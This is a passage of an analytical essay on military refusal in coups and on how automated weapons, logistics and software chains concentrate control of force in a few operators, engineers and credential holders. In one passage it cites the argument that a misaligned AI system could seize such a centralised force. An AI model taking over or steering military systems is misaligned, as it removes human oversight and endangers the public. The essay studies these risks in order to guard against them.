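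Others also have to learn of the refusal while they can still act on it. When an officer in a tank battalion outside the White House declared for the Russian government, Yeltsin climbed onto one of the tanks to address the crowd, and the plotters' state television broadcast the scene that evening. Soldiers all over the country could see that part of the army had changed sides. In Berlin, people learned of the refusal when the lights went out. But the leaders who heard of Xu's refusal feared a rebellion in the army, which strengthened their belief that they had to crush the protests. Most soldiers in the other armies had no reliable way of knowing that a general had refused.

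### Norms, incentives and expectations

Why people refuse is harder to establish. Samuel Huntington gave the classic norm-based explanation in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that an officer corps with its own expertise, sense of responsibility and corporate identity stays out of politics as a matter of professional duty, and so refuses to join a coup, provided civilians let it run its own affairs.

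Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains military obedience by incentives. It applies principal-agent theory, which economists use to study employers who cannot fully observe their employees, to civilian leaders and the military. Officers either "work", doing what civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk", which includes dragging their feet as well as open defiance. Their choice depends on how closely civilians monitor them and how likely punishment is. Feaver developed the theory for the United States, where nobody was expecting a coup. It needs some adapting for seizures of power, because in a self-coup the person monitoring the officers may be the one breaking the law.

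The remaining explanation is Singh's, that officers act on what they expect other officers to do and who they think will win.

A simple inequality can combine the three. Suppose an officer receives an order to help with a seizure and thinks it will succeed with probability *p*. If he refuses and it succeeds, the new rulers will notice his refusal with probability *d* and impose a punishment *P*. If he obeys and it fails, the lawful government will impose a punishment *Q*. Obeying also costs him *m*, the weight of his own objection to the act. He obeys only if

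p > (Q + m) / (dP + Q)

Norms enter through *m*, monitoring and punishment through *d*, *P* and *Q*, and expectations through *p*. If *P* = 10, *Q* = 5 and the plotter sees everything (*d* = 1), an officer with no objection of his own obeys once the plot's chance of success exceeds one third. A mild objection (*m* = 2.5) raises that threshold to one half. So does an even chance of shirking unnoticed (*d* = 0.5), even if the officer has no objection. When the chance of success is 40 per cent, both the officer who objects and the one who can shirk will refuse, and an observer who saw only their conduct could not tell which of them acted from conscience. The cases therefore help only where one of the quantities is extreme, or where it changes while the others stay the same.

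Xu's refusal is the clearest evidence for norms. He knew that his superiors would notice, he told friends he would rather face execution than become a criminal in history's eyes, and no other commander refused as he did. Only a large *m* seems to explain this. The party leadership was divided in mid-May, so he may have thought that Zhao could still prevail. But he still defended himself on principle at his trial, when Zhao had fallen and he had nothing to gain by it. He expressed no regrets when a newspaper found him in 2011.

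The Berlin case is hard to reconcile with Huntington's theory that professionalism keeps officers out of politics. The officers who met Noske that night were professionals, and their strong corporate identity made them unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers who were overthrowing the government. Samuel Finer made a similar objection in *The Man on Horseback* (1962), arguing that professional pride can push officers into politics as well as keep them out. A defender of Huntington could reply that truly professional officers would have protected the government, but if failing to do so proves that officers were not truly professional, no coup could count against the theory.

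A smaller putsch three years later suggests that the norm against firing on fellow soldiers had limits. In October 1923, units of the Black Reichswehr, a paramilitary force with links to the army, tried to seize power in Berlin and the fortress town of Küstrin. The colonel commanding the fortress detained their leader and called in regular troops, and one man died. The officers probably acted because the plotters were weak and looked certain to lose, rather than because they had come to respect the republic more since 1920, though the plotters were also less obviously comrades than Ehrhardt's brigade had been.

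Theories of military professionalism do not explain the actions of the strikers and clerks who beat Kapp. Many workers supported the Social Democrats in the government and had their own interests to defend. Striking also became safer with each person who joined, because Kapp could have shot a few strikers but could not punish 12 million. Because the ministers and the unions had called for the strike, people could expect others to join.

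Alpha Group's actions in 1991 allow a rough comparison of the same unit under two orders. In January it took part in an assault on the television tower in Vilnius, during the Soviet attempt to stop Lithuania's independence, and civilians died. In August, in Moscow, it did not storm the White House. If its men had a settled norm against attacking civilians, it should have stopped them in January too. Pay does not explain the change, since the head of the KGB had just doubled everyone's salary. The difference was that the people giving orders in August were less likely to be in office a month later. The plotters' acting president, Gennady Yanayev, had appeared on television with shaking hands, and a popular elected leader was inside the building. But the unit's men may also have learned from Vilnius, either that killing civilians was wrong or that they would get the blame. The second lesson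 would raise *Q* rather than *m*, and later testimony can hardly separate the two.

The troops' conduct in Seoul looks like a clear case of what Feaver calls shirking. They deployed, so no one could accuse them of mutiny, and then did the decisive part slowly or not at all. But the point at which they held back suggests a norm. Flying to the Assembly could pass as a lawful duty under martial law, while dragging out elected lawmakers to prevent a vote could not. Soldiers who cared only about who would win would have had no obvious reason to obey until that point and then hold back. Fear of prosecution could also explain why they held back there, since they were on camera and could expect to be identified.

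Huntington's norm gives a soldier in Seoul little guidance, because it requires him to obey the lawful civilian leader, who was the one giving the order. Huntington allowed officers to refuse illegal orders, but he wanted them to give considerable weight to the leader's own view of the law. To refuse Yoon, an officer needed the further norm that unlawful orders do not bind him. A colonel on a bridge at midnight had to decide alone how far that norm goes, and judges with months to consider an easier version of the question have disagreed. In one of Yoon's other cases, a lower court held that presidential aides had to carry out an instruction to issue press guidance, although the guidance contained falsehoods. The Seoul High Court disagreed in April 2026, ruling that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in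 prison on appeal*. The Supreme Court upheld the resulting seven-year sentence that July, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could get better evidence by asking officers in a survey how they would respond to an order, and independently randomizing whether it is lawful, whether anybody would notice a refusal, and how many colleagues have already refused. If legality made a large difference even where refusal was sure to fail and be punished, norms would be the main reason for refusing. If answers changed mainly with the number of colleagues refusing, the main reason would be expectations about what others will do. Officers risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would refuse, so the results would need checking against real conduct.

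For real cases, the best evidence dates from before the outcome was clear. Phone logs, messages and recorded orders show what an officer did while he still thought the seizure might succeed. A refusal is stronger evidence of norms if it came in the first hour rather than the last, or if nobody was likely to hear about it. The criminal trials in South Korea may produce unusually good evidence of this kind, because prosecutors have had to reconstruct who called whom and when.

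### How norms work through expectations

Even perfect data would not show exactly how much of a refusal to credit to norms, because a norm that some officers hold changes what the others expect. Suppose that two of Orvania's nine unit commanders will refuse to support the colonel whatever happens. The other seven have no objection to him, and each will refuse only if he expects at least four colleagues to refuse. If everyone believes that six of the nine are principled, the seven expect enough refusals, and all nine refuse. If everyone believes, correctly, that only two are, the seven support the colonel. The outcomes differ only because the officers' beliefs about the number of principled colleagues differ.

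Public acts help maintain a norm's reputation. Oaths and training matter partly because each officer sees his colleagues go through them too. South Korean television broadcast the verdict on Yoon live, so every officer could know that the others knew the penalty for obeying. A norm's reputation can also survive for years after the conviction behind it has weakened, and nobody may notice until someone tests the norm.

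The seven unprincipled commanders refuse only because they expect others to refuse. With too few colleagues, or no way to guess what those colleagues will do, they would stop refusing even though their values had not changed. The two principled commanders would still refuse, but two may not be enough to stop the seizure.

### Refusals that failed and obedience nobody tested

Famous failed coups include refusals, but that does not show that refusal made them fail. A fair count has to include refusals in coups that succeeded, such as that of the officer shot at Burma Camp. In Bavaria, while Kapp's putsch was collapsing in Berlin, the Social Democratic state government refused to install the emergency regime that the local army command demanded. It resigned, and the parliament replaced it with a right-wing government, so the refusal helped the people it was meant to stop.

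Refusal also failed in South Korea in December 1979, when General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army. The heads of the Special Warfare Command and the capital's garrison both opposed him, but their rank did not make their refusal effective, because Chun had allies lower down who would go around their superiors. Paratroopers from the Special Warfare Command arrested their own commander and killed the aide defending him, and Chun went on to rule the country. Forty-five years later, the heads of the same two commands sent troops to the Assembly for Yoon, and a colonel under one of them helped keep more from arriving.

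A proper test would involve checking all 491 attempts on Powell and Thyne's list, successful or not, for refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers found refusals in 60 of every 100 failed coups and 50 of every 100 successful ones. Coups that met with refusal would have failed 55 per cent of the time, and the others 44 per cent. That would be a real difference, but much smaller than one would guess from the stories of Moscow and Seoul. The comparison would still miss self-coups such as Yoon's, as well as abandoned plots, which may be where norms mattered most.

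Most obedience to the law is also untested. The soldiers who stopped short of the bridge in Seoul never had to decide whether to use force against a lawmaker. In Moscow, thousands of soldiers drove into the capital as ordered, and nobody knows what they would have done if Alpha had gone into the White House first. Hardly any officer in an established democracy has ever been ordered to seize power, so the clean record there is weak evidence that officers would refuse. Even ten refusals out of ten such orders would not show that officers almost always refuse. If each officer independently had a 26 per cent chance of obeying, all ten would still refuse about one time in twenty.

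## How many people do automated weapons and logistics still need?

Automated weapons still need crews, mechanics and analysts, and supply machines need people to load and repair them. Plotters who have a machine that can do a soldier's job can replace a soldier who refuses almost immediately, but these other workers could refuse too. Any count of the people automation removes has to account for them as well as the person at the controls.

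### How many machines one person directs

Operators can handle more machines when they do less for each one. Someone who steers drones by hand can fly one at a time. An operator who assigns tasks and leaves the flying to software can handle several, and one who only watches a swarm and steps in when it goes wrong can handle a hundred or more. A ratio of machines to operators therefore means little without a description of the operator's job.

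Most armed drones in daily use still have at least one operator each. A pilot and a sensor operator control each MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone, from a ground station. Most of the small attack drones that dominate the war in Ukraine have one pilot, who watches through video goggles and steers the drone into its target. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Pilots flying one drone at a time have therefore probably caused most of these casualties.

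Software has begun to take over the last part of a drone's flight. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece that relies on reporting by *The New York Times*, people had sent the drone towards the area, but its onboard AI reportedly picked its target. The drone had no parts for remote piloting. The evidence for this one strike comes from Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage. If they are right, the drone needed people to program and launch it, but nobody to control it in flight.

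The US Air Force plans to go further with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of them broad instructions, and its software worked out how to carry them out. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* lists six organisations that took part in this flight by a single drone. Later that month several of the drones flew in formation for the first time and practised attacks on distant aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The company that supplied the software did not disclose how many drones took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

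Published proposals for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) range from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter, but it is not clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage (Trevithick 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The drones should enter service around the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, that the Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032, along with 500 other new drones to succeed the Reaper. It plans an eventual fleet of 1,000 CCAs. If all 1,000 flew at once, directing them would take about 333 pilots at three drones each, or 125 at eight.

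The largest ratios of machines to operators come from trials and demonstrations. In January 2026 the Chinese military broadcast footage of one soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. DroneXL, a trade site, regards this as evidence of a real capability and considers scaling up to 2,000 or 20,000 drones an engineering problem. But the ratio of 200 to one excludes the people who loaded and drove the vehicles, and the footage does not show how the swarm would perform under enemy jamming.

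| System | Machines per operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 1 per crew of two | In service |
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | Usually 1 | In wartime use |
| US Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 1 in the October 2026 test, 3 to 8 proposed | Trials, with service expected around 2030 |
| US Navy patrol boats | Up to 13 | Trial in 2014 |
| US research swarm of drones and ground robots | More than 100 | Trial in 2021 |
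| Chinese fixed-wing drones | 200 | Demonstration in January 2026 |

### Why the ratio has a limit

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed a simple way to calculate the limit in 2003. If a machine can work alone for a time *n* and then needs an operator's attention for a time *i*, one operator can keep

F = (n + i) / i

machines busy. A drone that needs 30 seconds of attention after every three and a half minutes alone allows an operator to handle eight. With 200 drones that each need attention once every ten minutes, he has three seconds for each.

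In three seconds, an operator can notice a warning light but cannot judge whether a target is lawful. Better software can raise the number of machines per operator almost without limit, as DroneXL expects, but only by leaving the operator less to do for each one. Discussing the US Air Force's combat drones in December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, one of its senior acquisition officers, said operators were already overloaded. He warned that connecting everything would risk "drowning people in the data" unless the decisions left to them became simple.

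The 2021 swarm trial, run by the US military research agency DARPA, is the best evidence that simple decisions help keep commanders from being overloaded. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues found that the commanders' workload passed the overload threshold only about 3 per cent of the time. But the commanders mostly chose from tactics that others had prepared, and the machines carried no live weapons. A commander who had to approve each strike would soon need help from other people.

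### The people behind the machine

In the early 2010s the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Reaper in the air around the clock took about 180 people. Roughly a third worked at an airfield near the war zone, where they launched, landed, armed and repaired the aircraft. About a quarter flew it from bases in the United States or kept the control station and its communications working. The remaining two fifths or so watched the video, studied intercepted signals and wrote up what they found.

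The Air Force needed about 180 people for each aircraft in the air on a patrol, and much of that number comes from working in shifts. Keeping one post filled day and night all year takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and one person works perhaps 35 of them after leave and training. The two seats at the controls therefore need ten people. A patrol normally has four aircraft that take turns flying, so the Air Force needed about 45 people for each aircraft it owned.

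These proportions allow a rough estimate of what automation could save. In round numbers, 60 people work at the airfield, 45 in control and 75 in analysis. If each control team handled *k* aircraft and software did a share *a* of the analysis, each aircraft in the air would need about

N = 60 + 45/k + 75(1 − a)

people. Raising *k* from one to eight would reduce N from 180 to about 141. Automating 90 per cent of the analysis while leaving *k* at one would reduce it to about 113. With both changes it would be about 73, and 60 of those people would still be at the airfield with spanners and fuel hoses. The formula assumes that ground crews stay the same size, which newer aircraft may change.

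Analysis is also the work that militaries have automated fastest. Arab News reported that machine-learning systems helped the Israeli military raise its output from roughly 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 a day, about 700 times the earlier rate. In Ukraine, a former deputy defence minister said that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month. If each lasted an hour, watching them all would occupy about 350 people full time. Armies seem to have used the time saved to examine far more material than people could watch before, and neither figure is evidence that analysts lost their jobs.

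Small drones need far fewer people. The US military's official crew is two for the Raven, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that a soldier launches by hand. It flies for 60 to 90 minutes before the crew has to change the batteries. With five people for each post, as for the Reaper, keeping one Raven in the air around the clock would take about ten people, compared with 180 for a Reaper. But the Raven's view reaches only a few kilometres and nobody analyses its video at a distant base, so it needs fewer people largely because it does less.

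Attack drones in Ukraine typically have crews of two to four, including a pilot, someone to prepare the explosives and batteries, and often a navigator or driver. If four people launch ten drones a day and each flies for 20 minutes, they keep a drone in the air for 200 minutes, or about a seventh of the day. At that rate, keeping one drone in the air continuously takes nearly 29 people, not counting those in the workshops and factories that replace each crew's ten drones a day. Because each drone usually flies once and destroys itself, the number of people per strike is a better measure than the number per drone in the air.

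The total can also stay nearly the same while far fewer people decide whether to fire. Suppose four fighters each have a pilot and 20 people on the ground, for a total of 84. If three of the fighters become drones that the remaining pilot directs, the total falls only to 81, but the number of people in the air who could refuse to attack falls from four to one. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that combat drones in effect replace wingmen who could have questioned an order or hesitated. The drones have not entered service, so his description fits the planned force better than the present one.

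### Supply

In most modern armies, more people work in supply, transport and repair than in fighting units. These jobs are easier to automate, in part because a truck that stops by mistake does less harm than a weapon that fires by mistake. For years the US Army tested convoys in which one crewed truck led up to nine others that followed by themselves. With two soldiers to a crewed truck, a ten-truck convoy of this kind needs two people on the road instead of 20. Loading, unloading, refueling and repairing the trucks would still take as many people as before.

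Uncrewed supply has already worked in war on a small scale. From 2011 to 2014 the US Marine Corps used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters in Afghanistan, which carried about 2,000 tonnes of cargo to outposts. Marines and employees of the manufacturer ran them together. Ukrainian brigades now use ground robots to take ammunition to the front and bring back the wounded, commonly with an operator for each vehicle. The robots keep drivers out of the most dangerous few kilometres, but often an operator in a nearby cellar replaces the driver.

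On 1 October 2026 the US Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to add autonomous equipment to its supply units, among others, and to speed up the introduction of uncrewed boats for resupply by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These are orders to buy and reorganise, so they are little evidence of what units have today.

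Civilian warehouses have automated further but still need many workers. When Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, it employed about one and a half million people, most of them in its warehouses and delivery network. Robots move the shelves, while people pick awkward items, clear jams and repair the robots. Military depots handle spare parts, fuel and explosives in less regular packages, so they would probably keep a larger share of their staff.

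Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings to forecast when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. It reduces breakdowns and unnecessary inspections, but somebody still has to replace the part. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the armed services had made only limited progress with it, about two decades after the Pentagon first told them to adopt it. Planning software may reduce staffing more, because the staff officers who calculate loads, routes and stocks work entirely with information. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he was describing speed rather than staff cuts.

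### Jobs that went and jobs that moved

Automation has so far eliminated few whole military occupations. It has taken over parts of the work of people who watch video, propose targets and steer drones in the last seconds of flight. It will do the same to the jobs of wingmen and convoy drivers if plans work out. It has replaced little of the work of mechanics, armourers, battery crews and the people who maintain radio links.

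Other work has moved to companies. A unit with an autonomous drone no longer needs a skilled pilot for it, but it depends on the engineers who write and update the flight software. After the October formation flight, Shield AI, which makes the software, said it expected the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would require programmers on call, which an ordinary fighter squadron does not need. Contractors have also done some of the flying. From the mid-2010s the US Air Force paid companies to run some Reaper patrols, but only for surveillance, which left the firing to uniformed crews.

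The Pentagon also expects to need its own permanent workforce of robot operators and mechanics. In September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials setting it up gave themselves until 4 December 2026 to instruct the armed services on new careers in robotics, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

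A soldier who refuses an order risks a court martial, while a contractor can resign, and a company can sometimes withhold an update from every machine at once. The White House has tried to remove that last option through its June 2026 memorandum on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. The provision is meant to keep weapons working in war, but it would also remove a company's power to stop their misuse.

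### Rules on human judgment

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, whose current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not limit how many weapons one person may command. A single commander with a thousand drones could therefore comply if he sufficiently understood and controlled what they would do.

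The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them before they enter service. Two officials take part in both reviews, so four people in total must approve a weapon. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so an army could automate its whole supply system without this review.

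People have often misread the directive as a ban. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, while campaigners outside suspected the department of stockpiling them. The directive's stated aim is to prevent failures that lead to "unintended engagements". It requires those who use the weapons to follow the law of war, but it mainly guards against weapons doing what commanders did not intend, which would not be the problem if a commander used them to seize power.

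The directive is now under revision. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this puts the American policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

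Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon's planned update to its autonomous weapons directive would weaken testing or the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgment, and he asked the defence secretary what would prevent this (Gallego, 2026). He was mainly concerned about friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A Senate bill would put a requirement for human judgment and some of the directive's testing rules into law, but it does not spell out what human judgment would involve (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

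Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the systems in use. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

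Semafor reported that British officials were considering in mid-2026 whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members were debating similar changes. At the United Nations, 128 states agreed in September on a non-binding text that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require human supervision of the rest. Arab News reports that 76 states want a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia oppose.

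### Pressure to automate

Jamming gives armies a reason to reduce the human role even when the machine is the worse shot. Suppose a pilot hits the target with probability *q* while he has a radio link, jamming breaks the link with probability *j*, and an autonomous drone hits with probability *r* whether or not there is jamming. The autonomous drone does better when

r > (1 − j)q

If *q* is 0.6 and *j* is 0.7, the piloted drone succeeds 18 per cent of the time. An autonomous drone that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is then the better weapon, although it is only half as accurate as a piloted drone with a clear signal. Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by controlling piloted drones through a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and adds weight.

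Torges argues that competition makes automation hard to resist. Once one state automates, its rivals may feel forced to match it, and each gains endurance, speed and lower costs. The British official's remark about adversaries follows the same reasoning. But competing states also need weapons that work, and a commander who fears that his drones will attack his own side has reason to go slowly. Even Cropsey, who wants faster decisions, warned his team that "speed kills" and told them to take precautions.

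In early 2026 the Pentagon also took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls this unprecedented and notes that the department now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Such a clause would not formally permit a coup, which is unlawful, but someone would have to decide what is lawful during the first hours of a coup.

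### Why battlefield figures do not transfer to a seizure

In a NATO exercise called Hedgehog, ten Ukrainian drone operators wiped out two simulated battalions in a day, DroneXL reports. Two battalions usually have more than a thousand soldiers, so each operator defeated about a hundred. The operators had to destroy a force in open country, while people carrying out a coup need to hold buildings, detain particular people and face crowds without losing the support of the people watching. The exercise therefore doesn't show that ten operators could replace a thousand soldiers in a coup.

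Soldiers are still needed to detain people. In Seoul, blocking the vote would have required removing 40 lawmakers. That would have taken 80 soldiers, two per lawmaker, in addition to those holding back the crowd. Drones could have killed lawmakers but could not have carried them out alive, and a massacre on live television might have turned the hesitant officers against the president.

Robots can sometimes take prisoners. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said that its drones and ground robots had forced Russian soldiers to surrender without any infantry taking part in the attack. The Russians gave up because the robots had already attacked their position and would otherwise have destroyed it. They then walked to the Ukrainian lines, where people took charge of them. A minister hiding in an office with thousands of sympathisers outside would have less reason to surrender.

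It is harder to judge how many people a ruler would need to control crowds. Soldiers do this partly by standing in front of a crowd, talking to it and arresting people, while armed drones can only threaten or attack. A threat may be enough if the ruler is willing to kill. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had repeatedly attacked civilians in and around Kherson, Ukraine, spreading terror and driving thousands to leave. This suggests that drones could empty streets with far fewer people than a garrison would need, but it does not show that they could subdue a capital, because the victims lived near a front line and the attackers were a foreign army.

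Automated targeting is also less useful when both sides belong to the same army. It is easier for software to recognise a Russian tank in Ukraine than to tell a loyal battalion from a rebel one when both wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles. The people directing the weapons would have to specify which units were on which side, and during a coup they might not know.

Some battlefield figures overstate what a seizure would need. The 180 people behind a Reaper patrol keep it running year-round from the other side of the world. A single night would not require shifts, so it would take perhaps a fifth of them, or 36. A drone flying over its own capital would not need a satellite link, and analysts would have less to find because the locations of buildings such as the parliament are already known.

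Much of the support work also happens in advance. A soldier ordered into a truck can refuse on the night of the seizure, but a mechanic who repaired a drone the week before has already done his part, even if he objects to how it is used. Support staff can therefore do little to stop a seizure that lasts a few hours, although they could ground the machines within days by staying home. The 36 people whose work could not be done beforehand could still refuse that night, provided they knew what the flight was for.

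## Who holds the decisive roles when machines replace soldiers?

Only someone who can give a machine orders or change how it responds to them can send it to attack. Mechanics and fuel crews can ground it but not direct it. Automation removes many of the people who now pass orders down through an army, and it gives some power over the weapons to people who were never in the chain of command.

### One order in two armies

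Suppose the president of Orvania, the invented country, illegally orders the army to close the parliament building to stop the legislature from meeting. The order passes from the defence minister to the chief of staff, then to a brigade commander, who gives the task to a battalion of 500. The battalion has a commander, four company commanders, 16 platoon leaders and 479 other soldiers. Besides the president, 503 people have some part in closing the building.

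People at each level of the chain of command can obstruct the president in different ways. The minister can resign or insist on a written order. The chief of staff can ask military lawyers for an opinion and wait for it, and the brigade commander can report that no unit will be ready before morning. The battalion commander can halt his trucks short of the building, and a soldier at the door can let a legislator slip past. A refusal at a higher rank holds back more people. The battalion commander can hold back 500 and a platoon leader about 30, while a soldier can hold back only himself. But if the soldiers all refuse, the president cannot find 479 substitutes in an evening.

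Suppose 300 armed robots and drones do the battalion's work. The chief of staff passes the order to one operator, who instructs the machines to let nobody into the building. Planning software divides the mission among groups of machines, and a lead machine in each group assigns positions to the others. Only the minister, the chief of staff and the operator have handled the president's order. None of them is at the building, where a soldier might have realised that the woman arguing with a robot was a legislator.

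| Step | People who can obstruct it in a human army | People who can obstruct it in the automated army |
|---|---|---|
| The president gives the order | Defence minister, legal advisers | The same |
| Senior officers plan the operation | Chief of staff, brigade commander and their staffs | Chief of staff and whoever still checks the software's plan |
| A unit receives the task | Battalion commander | One operator |
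| The unit divides the task | 4 company commanders, 16 platoon leaders | Nobody |
| Someone uses force | 479 soldiers | Nobody at the building |
| Others keep the force running | Drivers, signallers, mechanics | Maintenance crews, engineers, credential holders, suppliers |

No army has a force like this, and it would struggle with some of the tasks soldiers had in Seoul, such as carrying people out of a building unharmed. But the example shows that nearly all the opportunities to refuse that automation removes are at the bottom of the chain of command, among people who would have seen what the order meant.

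### What the remaining people can do

Automation can make senior commanders either easier or harder to bypass. In 1979 General Chun got around the heads of two South Korean commands because he had allies among their subordinates. In an automated force, a plotter might need only one cooperative operator, or a system he can command directly. But if the machines cannot start a mission without a particular general's approval, that general can stop all of them, which neither South Korean commander could do with his troops. The American chain of command already has few people at the top, running from the president through the defence secretary to the commander responsible for a region or function. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises and passes on orders but commands no forces. Most Americans who could refuse an unlawful military order therefore serve further down, where machines are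 starting to replace people.

In the automated Orvania, the operator is the last person who can start an attack, delay it or refuse. But another trained operator could replace him within minutes, while briefing a replacement battalion takes hours. Operators may also have little time to judge what they are approving. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that someone who approves a thousand recommended targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 29 seconds for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that operators are most inclined to trust the machine too much in fast fighting or when communications fail, when it may also be impossible for anyone to step in. Both groups want tighter rules, but the time problem would exist under any rules.

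Engineers can affect many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Someone who could release an update for a fleet of armed drones could change how the drones behave or withhold a repair they need. Companies normally have different people write, review, test and approve a change, so a malicious one needs several people unless one of them can skip these steps. Engineers have most of their influence before a coup begins. A change released a month earlier could decide the outcome, but an engineer who hears about the coup on the night has little time to write one.

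Administrators of the authorization system, which controls whose orders a weapon accepts, can lock out a commander or admit someone with no lawful authority. Armies have good reason to keep this group small, because every additional administrator is someone a spy could recruit or a hacker could impersonate. But a plotter inside the army then has fewer people to win over. A president staging a self-coup may not need the administrators' help, because the president's credentials are already valid.

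Suppliers outside the army provide the AI models, the computers that run them and the links that carry orders. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare* describes the Pentagon's growing dependence on privately developed software. Among the big contractors, Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). A company several steps up the supply chain from a weapon may therefore have some control over how it works, though a contractor that already has a copy of a model may not need the developer's continued help.

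Suppliers have refused armed forces before. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that Israeli intelligence had used the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Musk's refusal worked because Ukraine had no other network ready that night. Microsoft acted weeks after the reports appeared, and by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

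These suppliers can usually stop a force but not direct it, and greater autonomy may take away their ability to stop it. A weapon built to keep working when an enemy jams its link will also keep working when the company that runs the link cuts it off. No satellite company could have stopped the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, because the drone had no parts for remote piloting.

### A single point of failure

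Torges's October 2026 article explains why losing subordinate commanders is dangerous even if every machine works as designed. Torges describes an army as a network of nodes, each of which receives an order, breaks it into smaller orders and passes them on. After many steps, an order to take an island becomes an instruction to steer one ship to a set of coordinates. The nodes have to obey for the army to function. But human nodes keep a little independence, so they can question an order that does not fit what they see, slow down a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, meaning so plainly illegal that a soldier has a duty to refuse it. A corrupt order from high up therefore doesn't automatically reach everyone below.

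Software could obey orders as soldiers do, but without their independence. Torges expects this change to start with the machines nearest the fighting and move up the chain of command. First a pilot directs several drones, then he directs a lead drone that directs the others, and then software coordinates several such groups. In the extreme case, one person commands a network that carries out whatever he wants. Anyone who controlled that position would control the whole force. That could be a hacker, an insider staging a coup or, Torges adds, a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

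The danger grows even before one person can control the whole force, because a plotter needs only the people who control a decisive share of it. Suppose 30 per cent of Orvania's army is enough to seize power. Its 10,000 soldiers form 20 battalions of 500, so a plotter needs six battalion commanders and has to hope that their 3,000 troops will follow them. If five operators each direct a fifth of an automated force of the same strength, he needs only two operators. Since six commanders is already a small number, the main advantage for the plotter is that he no longer depends on 3,000 soldiers to obey.

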